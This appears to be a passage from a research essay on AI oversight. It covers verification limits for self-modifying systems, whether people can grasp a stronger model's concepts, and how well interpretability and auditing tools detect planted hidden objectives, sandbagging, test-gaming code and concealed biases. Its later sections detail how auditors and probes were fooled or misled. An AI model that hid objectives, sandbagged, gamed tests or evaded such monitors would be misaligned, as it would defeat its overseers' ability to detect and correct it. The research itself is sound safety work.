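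The obvious repairs have drawbacks. T can prove that some weaker systems are reliable, but then each successor has to use weaker mathematics than the one before. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, showed that looser rules cause a different problem. An agent may leave an important task to its successor because it trusts the successor to do it. If every successor reasons the same way, the task never gets done. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with bounded resources, so limiting computing time doesn't remove the obstacle either. Reasoning with probabilities looks more promising. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason this way, and they sketch some first results for agents that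 maximise expected utility.

Löb's theorem becomes a problem when an AI system has to decide by proof whether to replace the rules it reasons by. Human overseers are in a better position, and designers can keep that decision for themselves. Mathematicians trust their axioms partly because people have used them for a century without finding a contradiction, not because of a proof from those same axioms. An evaluator can rely on a proof checker in the same way. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026) that if a self-modifying system must supply a proof with every modification, people can prove properties of the whole system. They still have to trust the proof system itself, and their reasons for trusting it have to come from outside it.

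### A question that a trusted system can't answer

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at the same time. Their definitions are strict:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
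- A system is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The simplest version of Panigrahy and Sharan's proof concerns a system A that judges whether a given program always stops. They construct a program that runs A on the program's own code. If A answers that the program always stops, the program runs forever. If A gives any other answer, the program stops at once.

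A safe system A can't answer that this program stops, because giving that answer would make the program run forever. A therefore gives some other answer, and the program stops. Anyone who accepts that A is safe can use this reasoning to prove that the program stops, but A can never give that answer, so by definition it is not an AGI. Training a new version of A to handle this program doesn't help, because the same construction produces another program that the new version can't handle.

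The result also holds for finite problems, so the fact that real computers are finite doesn't avoid it. For any size T, there is a network of points and connections in which a person who trusts the system can prove in a few lines that no route leads from one given point to another, while the system needs almost T steps to find out. Panigrahy and Sharan also relaxed the definition of safety to require only that the system's probabilities be right to within 0.25. Even then, there is a program that stops with a probability of at least 0.99 that the system must decline to judge.

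The theorem is correct, but it depends heavily on its definition of AGI, under which one contrived program is enough to disqualify a system that can answer every other question anybody cares about. People would fail a similar test. Suppose a mathematician never makes a false claim, and a program runs forever if and only if she announces that it will stop. She can't truthfully announce that it will stop, although a colleague who trusts her can prove that it will. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they don't claim human reasoning is superior, and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest, more speculatively, that questions about the system itself might come up in practice once systems become general enough. Even then, a safe system would just answer "don't know", as an overseer would want.

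### Guarantees for systems that rewrite themselves

A preprint from June 2026 makes the broadest claim. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting certificate of safety. He represents self-modification as a rule Φ that turns each program x into its successor Φ(x). He then considers the set of programs for which modification makes no difference to safety:

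PRESERVE = {x : x is safe if and only if Φ(x) is safe}

He assumes that Φ depends only on what a program does, not on its code, that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never answers is unsafe and stays unsafe. Under these conditions, whether a program belongs to PRESERVE also depends only on what it does, and some programs belong while others don't. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide membership for every program.

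Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can determine whether a system that is known to be safe now will still be safe after its next modification. This doesn't follow, as one of his own examples shows, in which a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input. The rule Φ keeps the program's answer for the input 0 and makes its successor run forever on every other input. No successor is ever safe, so anyone who knows that the current program is safe also knows that the next one won't be. PRESERVE is undecidable here only because it is hard to find out whether the current program is safe.

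Under other rules the question is undecidable, for example if the successor stops answering for good once it reaches an input for which the old program output 7. No algorithm can always assess such rewrites in advance. But systems that change can still have lasting guarantees. A chess program could replace its method of choosing moves every night while a small fixed routine checks every move and plays the first legal one if the new method breaks a rule or takes too long. A proof about the routine would cover every future version. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem doesn't apply if designers limit the permitted modifications in ways like this, but he thinks such limits sacrifice some capacity for self-improvement.

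He also argues that using AI systems to supervise other AI systems requires an endless chain of supervisors. A supervisor weaker than the system it supervises will miss something, and one that is strong enough needs a supervisor of its own. To show that weak supervisors miss things, he proves that for any verifier with a limited set of tests, some system passes every test and misbehaves on other inputs. This is a good argument against relying on tests, but the verifiers in his proof see only the system's behaviour on the test inputs, not its code. A simple proof checker can confirm a claim about every input, as with the binary adder, and unlike the supervisors in his theorem, it doesn't need to rewrite itself.

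Gumbau Mezquita's results on finite machines answer an earlier proposal by Melo and colleagues to use only AI systems that always stop. He replies that it is possible in principle to check one fixed finite machine completely, but this can take far too long. Chess, for example, has about 10⁴⁴ positions by his figure, too many for any computer to go through. He adds that no algorithm can decide every statement about all finite machines at once, a consequence of a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot. People can still prove particular statements about machines of every size.

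### The cost of running only what has a proof

Gumbau Mezquita concludes from these results that no verifier for sufficiently general systems is sound, complete and tractable. A sound verifier never approves an unsafe system, a complete one approves every safe system, and a tractable one finishes in a reasonable time. Proof-carrying code gives up completeness, so the computer rejects safe programs that come without a proof.

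If an AI system may run only programs it can prove correct, how much work it can do depends on how many useful programs it can prove. In the vericoding benchmark, the best single model in 2025 failed on about a third of the Dafny tasks and most of the Lean ones. Under this rule, it would have had to abandon those tasks, even though it had probably written a correct program for many of them. It would have lost more in ordinary work, where programs are longer and seldom come with a specification.

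Verification also causes delays. Gumbau Mezquita points out that a system has to stop after each modification until the verifier has finished. If it keeps working in the meantime, an unchecked version is acting, even if the verifier never makes a mistake. An hour's wait would hardly matter for a system that modifies itself once a month, but it would remove most of the advantage of self-improvement for one that does so every few seconds.

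Yudkowsky objected to restricted systems on the grounds that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't stop another company from building a dangerous AI six months later. Developers who run only systems with proofs may therefore protect people from their own systems but not from the more capable ones that others build without proofs. To prevent that, the proof requirement would have to be built into everybody's chips, as Tegmark and Omohundro proposed.

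## Would people understand the concepts of a more capable model?

Reading a model's activations doesn't slow the model down or limit it to running programs that have a proof, but it only helps if people can recognise what they find. Yudkowsky expected the contents of large networks to be alien to people, whereas Chris Olah expected this only of systems more capable than humans.

### Olah's curve

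Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* includes a graph Olah drew of how readable models are at each level of capability. The simplest models are easy to read. In a linear regression that predicts house prices, for example, the number that multiplies floor area is the price of an extra square metre. Somewhat larger models are much harder to read. Olah's theory was that they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that don't quite match anything real, and that concepts become crisper as capacity grows. He had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to read than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. He guessed that this trend would continue until roughly human-level performance, after which models would use concepts that were still crisp but quite alien.

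If he is right, interpretability will work on systems up to human level but perhaps not far beyond it. Hubinger thought this would still be quite useful if AI progress is gradual.

The graph showed a hypothesis from 2019, not measurements. In 2023 Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel tested the part where models are supposed to become more readable. They showed people pictures that strongly activated a unit in an image model and pictures that didn't, then asked which of two new pictures would activate it. They collected more than 130,000 answers about units from nine models. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to interpret. No newer model did better on this test than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the network Olah had used as evidence of progress, which was then almost a decade old. The experiment covered single units in image models,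 though, and sparse autoencoders might give a different result.

The predicted fall in interpretability beyond human ability is harder to test, because when people can't recognise a feature, the model's concept might be alien or confused, or the tool might have extracted it badly.

### Reasons to expect shared concepts

The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* applies Olah's graph to several kinds of concept. For everyday objects, it predicts no fall in interpretability. A weak image classifier may identify dogs by confused features and a better one by roughly the features people use. An even better one may keep using those features, because there may be no better way to tell what is a dog. But people have replaced the concepts of physics repeatedly since ancient Greece, and a more capable system would probably replace them again. People also invent concepts for a purpose, such as "pawn",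 which nobody would need without chess. An advanced system might invent many of these for activities that people have never thought about.

On this view, a model could have a familiar concept of a person but an unfamiliar theory of how to influence people. An overseer could find the concept in the model's activations and still not understand how the model planned to use it.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives a more general reason to expect shared concepts. According to his natural abstractions hypothesis, basic features of the world lead almost any kind of learner to the same concepts. For example, the exact positions of the molecules in a box of gas make no difference to someone across the room. Temperature and pressure capture nearly everything that matters from there, so any system that learns to predict gases should arrive at something like them.

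Wentworth and David Lorell have developed theorems about when one learner's concepts must appear in another's. A simplified case shows the idea. Let X₁ be the front half of a photograph and X₂ the back half, let M be a variable inside a model, and let H be the human concept "there is a dog in the picture". Make two assumptions:

- M accounts for everything the two halves have in common, so for someone who knows M, seeing X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
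- A person can work out H from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Then M determines H. Once M is fixed, the two halves are independent, so the value of H worked out from the front must be independent of the value worked out from the back. But these are the same value, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it never varies, so H is fixed too.

The argument also works with the roles reversed, but then the assumptions are much harder to satisfy. For people's concepts to determine the model's, people's concepts would have to account for everything the two halves have in common. If some breeds have a disease that subtly affects both the ears and the tail, and no vet has noticed, the model can have a concept that people lack. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect that a capable model will contain concepts people already have, but it doesn't show that people have all of the model's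 concepts. H could still be hard to find, since the calculation that determines H from M could be very complicated.

A related claim about neural networks is the platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at MIT proposed in 2024. It holds that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on the same representation of the world. Using captioned pictures, they compared which pictures a vision model placed close together with which captions a language model placed close together. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest agreement score was about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and his colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

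Later tests partly support the hypothesis. In 2025 researchers at Cornell University translated between the internal codes of different text models without any examples of the same text encoded by both, which would be impossible if the models arranged texts in unrelated ways. In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that common similarity scores rise with network size. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the models still agreed on which items were close neighbours. Even strong convergence among these models would be limited evidence about alien concepts, because they all learned from pictures and texts that people made.

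DeepMind's AlphaZero is a better test of whether a system needs human data to learn human concepts, because it learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that many human chess concepts can still be predicted accurately from AlphaZero's activations. Many of these became predictable at around the same stage of training, when the program's knowledge of openings was also developing quickly.

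Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, held views much like Olah's before he knew of them. In an interview he later summarised in his Alignment Newsletter, he said he expected systems to become more interpretable as they start using human concepts. He thought that even a system ten times as intelligent as people would probably still use concepts people can understand, and that people should then leave the oversight of much stronger systems to that one. "Ten times as intelligent" has no agreed meaning, and Shah offered the claim as a guess. His main reason for optimism was instead that researchers would see warning signs and act on them.

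### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero has learned many human concepts, but it plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) investigated whether some of that extra strength comes from concepts people lack, and whether people can learn them.

AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, guided by a neural network. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a direction v in the network's activations that could explain the preference:

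make ‖v‖₁ as small as possible, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations after t moves of the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ for those after t moves of a worse one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and making it small leaves most of them at zero. The calculation has to exclude v = 0, which would meet the condition without explaining anything. For a plan that works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

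To find concepts that were likely to be new, the researchers used only positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the candidates twice:

1. They looked for a weaker version of AlphaZero that didn't yet know the concept, showed it example positions with AlphaZero's answers, and tested it on other positions with the same concept. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
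2. They checked whether the activations from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce v better than activations from human games. This removed another 27.1 per cent of what was left.

Out of 10,000 candidates, about 175 would survive both filters. The researchers also used the activations to estimate how much more AlphaZero's games contained than human ones. In the most promising layer, the activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions, about 5 per cent more than the 7,857 for the same number of positions from human games.

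Four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions, then took part in a three-phase experiment. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
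|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on 8, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, which provoked the opponent to push a pawn, and only then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, so several moves later AlphaZero could give up its queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for two pieces worth 6 in total and still be better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. Each idea was known separately, but the combination was new to the grandmaster. He scored 0 out of 4 on this concept before studying it and 2 out of 4 afterwards.

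The players did worse with other concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying a concept about space, but missed it in a similar puzzle afterwards. AlphaZero would leave its king in the centre and stay a pawn down, which goes against what players learn. The grandmasters also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another one.

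Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because there were only four players. They also acknowledge that the first puzzles might simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves, though players this strong do that anyway. A control group would have helped to settle this. When the student was a neural network, lessons about one concept worked much better than lessons from random positions, but the researchers didn't make this comparison with people. Because of the filters, the study also can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts a person could learn.

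The grandmasters had good reason to accept the new ideas because they could follow the continuations and see who ended up with the better position. If AlphaZero were wrong about a position, strong players or other programs could show it by playing the position out. The evidence that the concepts are new is weaker, because the researchers measured novelty inside AlphaZero's own network.

How the players learned may matter most for oversight. The researchers couldn't name the concepts, and they warned that their own descriptions might miss some of the depth. They taught by example, and some of the world's best players needed considerable time to learn a few concepts from a program that wasn't hiding anything.

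### Features in models of proteins and genomes

Models trained on biological data may also have learned things that people don't know. In 2024 Elana Simon and James Zou of Stanford University trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a model trained on the amino acid sequences of proteins. They compared the resulting features with a database of what biologists know about each part of a protein. In some layers more than 2,500 features closely matched known concepts, such as the sites where proteins bind other molecules, compared with at most 46 single neurons.

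One feature was active on a particular short pattern, including in a protein for which the database didn't list the pattern. Other records indicated that the protein belonged to the family that has this pattern, so the feature had revealed an omission in the database. The Arc Institute's Evo 2, which was trained on DNA, has similar features. Some mark the boundaries between the protein-coding and noncoding parts of a gene, and others mark DNA that viruses have left in bacteria.

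In both cases the researchers could interpret the features because biologists had already discovered the same structures by other means, often decades earlier. That is good evidence that the tools find something real and that these models learned concepts people share, but neither case is an example of people understanding an entirely new concept. A feature that matches nothing in any database might be a discovery or an accident of training, and it would take a laboratory experiment to find out which. Biologists can do that experiment because proteins exist outside the model, but overseers have no comparable database or experiment for a feature that seems to represent an intention to deceive.

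### What a model can put into words

A language model could also tell people about its concepts, if it has words for them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) investigated which of a model's internal representations it can put into words, working mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from small changes to the activations in one layer. It calculates how such a change would affect the model's last layer, both at the current word and at later ones, and averages the effect over a thousand texts:

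J = average of (change in the last layer at position t′) / (change in layer ℓ at position t), for t′ at or after t

To score every item in the vocabulary, the researchers multiply the activations h by J, rescale the result, and multiply it by W, the matrix the model uses to turn its last layer into word scores. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to say at some point. Averaging over many texts separates what the model could talk about from what it is about to say.

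For example, the researchers gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" part of the activations with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the replacement produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time. When they asked a larger model, Opus 4.5, for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in that order in successive layers.

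The lens can read only a small part of the activations. About 25 of its words are active at a time in the middle layers, and together they never account for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. When the researchers extracted the model's representation of a concept, the lens could read only 6 to 7 per cent of it. But this small part had most of the effect on which concept the model named. When the researchers replaced it, the substitute was among the model's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when they replaced the other 93 per cent of the representation.

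The rest of the activations also affect the model's behavior. In another test, the model was given a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" through the lens. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. So the model was still using information about the passage's language that the replacement hadn't changed.

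The lens can also fail to show information the model uses. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked the model how long a line was.

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten most active lens words at every position in a range of layers. In the strongest version of this test, the model could answer almost none of the questions that need an unstated intermediate step, such as the one about the spider. It did about as well as before at judging whether a review was positive and at answering multiple-choice general-knowledge questions. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its working.

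This is encouraging for overseers because a plan to deceive someone seems likely to involve several steps of reasoning. In one alignment test, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. Removing these words made the model behave maliciously, which it had not done before. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". Most of the features outside the readable part seem to deal with grammar and bookkeeping.

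However, each direction that the lens uses belongs to one item in a vocabulary drawn from texts that people wrote. If a language model had a concept like the ones the grandmasters learned, no single word would fit it, and the lens might show a handful of loosely related words or nothing useful. Gurnee and colleagues have extended the lens to some longer phrases, but they say it captures the underlying structure only approximately and incompletely. It can miss even ordinary concepts. Replacing small numbers often failed to change the answer, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model calculates with them somewhere else or represents them in a way that doesn't match the words.

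A stronger model may also do more of its work where the lens can't read it, if it can do in one automatic step what a weaker model has to reason through. The study takes its title from a comparison with a theory of how information becomes conscious in the brain. That comparison is controversial, and the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss it at length in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, but overseers can use the lens whether or not it holds.

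### AI assistants as readers

Even if a model's concepts are all familiar, there are too many for people to read one by one. The gender experiment involved only 67 features, but Anthropic found 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet. At a minute each, one person working full time would need about 250 years to read them.

Hubinger replied to Olah that the curve falls at the end because it assumes a human overseer. With an "amplified" overseer, a person whose abilities AI systems extend, he thought interpretability might keep improving or at least plateau at a high level. Shah's plan to have slightly weaker systems oversee stronger ones depends on the same idea. Tegmark's conjecture that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of what they know also depends on it in part, since a more capable assistant might then be better at explaining what it finds.

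Transluce, a research lab that works on AI oversight, trains assistants specifically to describe features. An assistant reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description, such as "mentions of tax law". Another language model gets only the description and predicts how active the feature will be on other passages. Transluce scores the description by how close the predictions are to the real activity, and uses the scores to train the assistant. An assistant built from a model with 8 billion weights wrote better descriptions than the much larger GPT-4. Transluce's researchers take this as evidence that a system can become very good at oversight without becoming more capable in general. If so, people might oversee a powerful model with a small one that is less likely to have dangerous abilities.

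Other researchers train a language model to read activations directly. They record one model's activations while it processes a text they know, and train a second model to answer questions about the text from those activations. They can then ask the second model questions whose answers they don't know, such as whether the first model believes it is being tested.

Both approaches move the work of producing evidence to the assistant. Transluce's method also automates part of the checking, because anyone can compare predicted activity with real activity without understanding the feature. This makes it harder for the assistant to lie, since a misleading description would still have to predict well. The researchers acknowledge that an assistant could also raise its score by writing in a way that happens to suit the predicting model. When they compared descriptions by hand, the higher-scoring ones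 seemed better.

The method is least reliable when a description is nearly right. In an invented example, a feature tracks payments that an auditor couldn't trace, and the assistant describes it as "payments hidden from an auditor". If the two differ on only 5 of 1,000 test passages, the description will score very well, but those 5 might be exactly the cases where the auditor has looked and found nothing. An assistant that lacks the concept of a payment an auditor couldn't trace may be unable to notice the difference.

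The assistant also has to explain a truly new concept in words people already have. Transluce's researchers hope that complicated concepts will turn out to be combinations of simple ones that people can check separately, and the chess puzzle about the bishop gives that hope some support. If a concept can't be broken down this way, the assistant could teach it by example, as Schut and colleagues did, but that requires experts with time to learn. If neither approach works, the assistant may be able to predict what the feature does but not explain what it means, an outcome the Alignment Research Center accepts.

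An assistant therefore has to understand the model's concepts, be honest about them and explain them in terms that people can judge. The first requirement conflicts with Transluce's hope of using small assistants, because a small model may not have the concepts that make a large one hard to interpret. A chain of assistants, each slightly more capable than the last, could narrow that gap, but errors would accumulate. If each of ten assistants passed on 95 per cent of what mattered, people would receive about 60 per cent of it.

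With millions of features, people would still decide which findings count as alarming, but only among those the assistant showed them. If it selected ten features for review, it would already have judged all the others harmless.

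## Can readings of internals be trusted without known answers?

A manufacturer can calibrate a thermometer by putting it in melting ice and then in boiling water, where the right readings are 0 and 100 degrees Celsius. If both readings are right, people have good reason to trust it at 40 degrees and less reason to trust it at 400. Researchers check interpretability tools in much the same way, by trying them on a model whose behaviour they already know. If a tool finds what is there, they trust it a little more on models they know less about.

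Researchers can know the right answer either because they planted the behaviour themselves or because people can judge it without the tool, as when a chatbot helps with a harmful request. Neither applies when a system hides something its overseers wouldn't recognise. Trusting a tool on such a system means assuming that it works as well on problems that arise on their own as on planted ones, and as well on very capable models as on the ones researchers usually test.

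### Games with a planted answer

In 2025, Samuel Marks and other researchers at Anthropic tested this with an auditing game. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and teams that didn't know the objective tried to find it. Three of the four teams succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026).

A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. An AI agent can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, researchers gave the same model to an agent that could talk to it, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13 per cent of runs and tended to get stuck on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. If the runs were independent, four of them would include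 at least one success about 43 per cent of the time. So pooling probably gained less than it could have, either because the agents fail in similar ways or because it is hard to tell the right finding from the wrong ones.

Anthropic reports that the interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to winning this game. In one example, the agent used the tools and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. But Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent, so it warns that the results may not be representative.

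### What the tools added in a larger test

To find out which tools help in general, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One behaviour is deferring to users even when the users are wrong, and another is subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models through example conversations and in others through documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

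The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent without using the target's internals. Each had a second AI model write many varied prompts that took the target out of its usual role, for instance by getting it to write the user's next message. Tools that used the target's internals worked much less well. The table shows how the average success rate with five such tools differed from chat alone.

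| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Roughly none |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

Access to the models' internals helped with the easiest models and slightly hurt with the harder ones. One reason an extra tool can hurt, even though the agent could ignore it, is that it can mislead the agent. For example, one method shifted a model's activations toward honesty. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

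Even a correct reading of a model's internals may not be enough to reveal its behaviour. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. Its sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competition problems, but the agent investigating it didn't follow up on this clue. It asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. In another case, the agent discovered that a model was biased against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs when it used a sparse autoencoder, compared with 1 of 16 when it used chat alone. With either of two questioning tools, it discovered the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

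A stronger auditor might make better use of the readings, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect how a tool is packaged to matter less as agents improve. They tested only narrowly trained models, which may be easier to read than a model whose bad behaviour developed gradually.

### Models that explain themselves badly

A comparison like this depends on how much the model reveals when questioned. If a model describes its own behaviour accurately, nobody needs to inspect its internals, and a tool that seems useful may have helped only by prompting better questions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando* by deciding in advance how truthful each model would be.

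They trained 720 copies of a small language model to follow a hidden rule when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each case listed ten facts, and the rule depended on one to four of them. Some models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some got no training in explanation, and some learned to give a confident explanation that cited only irrelevant facts. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's other ninety.

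Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much any tool can help:

0 ≤ (best accuracy with the tool) − (best accuracy without it) ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), that the tool's output gives about the model's next decision beyond what the auditor could learn from the ten decisions, the model's explanation and the new case. To raise the best possible accuracy by 5 percentage points, a tool has to supply at least 0.005 nats, since √(0.0025) = 0.05. If I is zero, the tool can't raise that accuracy.

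The table shows the auditor's average accuracy in per cent. An auditor that always guessed the more common answer would be right 50 to 60 per cent of the time.

| What the auditor had besides the ten decisions | No training in explanation | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
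| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. It was the best tool whenever the model's explanation was missing or false, which is when interpretability is supposed to help. But it added only about 4 to 5 points in those cases, and the sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement. When the rule depended on four facts, every method scored about 60 per cent or less.

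Zhong and colleagues also worked out why most of the tools failed. They checked whether each tool highlighted a fact more strongly when it was part of the rule. For relevance patching, being in the rule explained 56 per cent of the variation in the scores. For the logit lens, an older method that translates a model's middle layers into words, it explained only 2 per cent, while 47 per cent depended on which fact it was. The logit lens mostly showed what the model was reading about, whether or not the model used it. A feature labelled "deception" could mislead an overseer in the same way, since it might be active because the model is deceiving someone or because it is reading a spy novel.

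### When the planting changes the result

The way researchers plant a behaviour can affect the result as much as the tool does. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 of the *Pando* models. Many had become worse in ways unrelated to the hidden rule. They scored 86 per cent as high as the original model on a test of ordinary conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's.

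The researchers then planted the same rules by a gentler method, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This restored much of the general ability the models had lost, and the logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered the most. In a second set of 19 models, the logit lens again did better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Some of the tool's poor results may therefore come from damage to the models.

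Tests on models with planted behaviours can also overstate how well a tool works. Training a model on documents about a behaviour can leave traces of the topic in its activations, which a tool can find even when the model is processing unrelated text. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on many kinds of planted models, because nobody knows which kind most resembles a future system whose problem was not planted.

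Most planted models are also built without anyone trying to defeat the auditor. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team at the UK AI Security Institute try to fool another. The first team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged (hid an ability during a test), and gave the other three odd habits to confuse the auditors.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and classified one of the five models correctly. They missed a sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. In the second phase they were also allowed to train the models, and classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. Tools that read the activations gave correct evidence of deception in one sandbagging model, which made them more useful than reading transcripts. But they also raised false alarms, and the auditors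 found it hard to know when to believe them. Results from one team and a handful of models are little evidence of how often such methods fail. They show that a tool's record on cooperative cases may not hold when somebody is trying to defeat it.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a task where people could judge the answer themselves. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect whether a user was asking a chatbot for something harmful, including when the user had disguised the request. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, one of the simplest tools there is. A probe gives the activations h a score

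w · h + b

and training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b so that harmful requests score high and harmless ones score low.

The probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of disguise they hadn't seen in training. No single autoencoder feature came close. A combination of about 20 features did well on familiar disguises but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on new disguises than one trained on the activations themselves, so the autoencoder had probably lost some of the information that mattered.

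They did find one use for the features, which showed that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets. Marks and his colleagues found the gender signal in their classifier in much the same way. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that simple methods could find such flaws about as well. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by the same researchers, says that an autoencoder's apparent advantage repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a good simple alternative.

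After these results, the DeepMind team gave less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. It planned to compare models before and after training, study models with planted deception and interpret models that reason at length. Smith and colleagues still thought autoencoders were useful for investigating strange behaviour and kept them as one tool among others.

Probes work well because people have labelled their training examples. If nobody can tell which of a system's actions are deceptive, nobody can label them, and a probe trained on easier cases has to generalise to the hard ones. Sparse autoencoders were meant to find the important concepts without labels, so their failure matters for oversight even though probes did so well.

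Autoencoders can also give a convincing but wrong account of a network. In an invented example, a layer has two activations, one tracking whether a text mentions a payment and the other whether it mentions secrecy. If the training texts always mention both together, the activations might always be (2, 2). One autoencoder could use two features, each with an activity of 2, for a total of 4. Another could use a single feature pointing between the two, with an activity of 2√2, or about 2.83. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, but training penalises total activity, so it favours the second. Researchers would find one feature for secret payments and might never learn that the network represents payment and secrecy separately.

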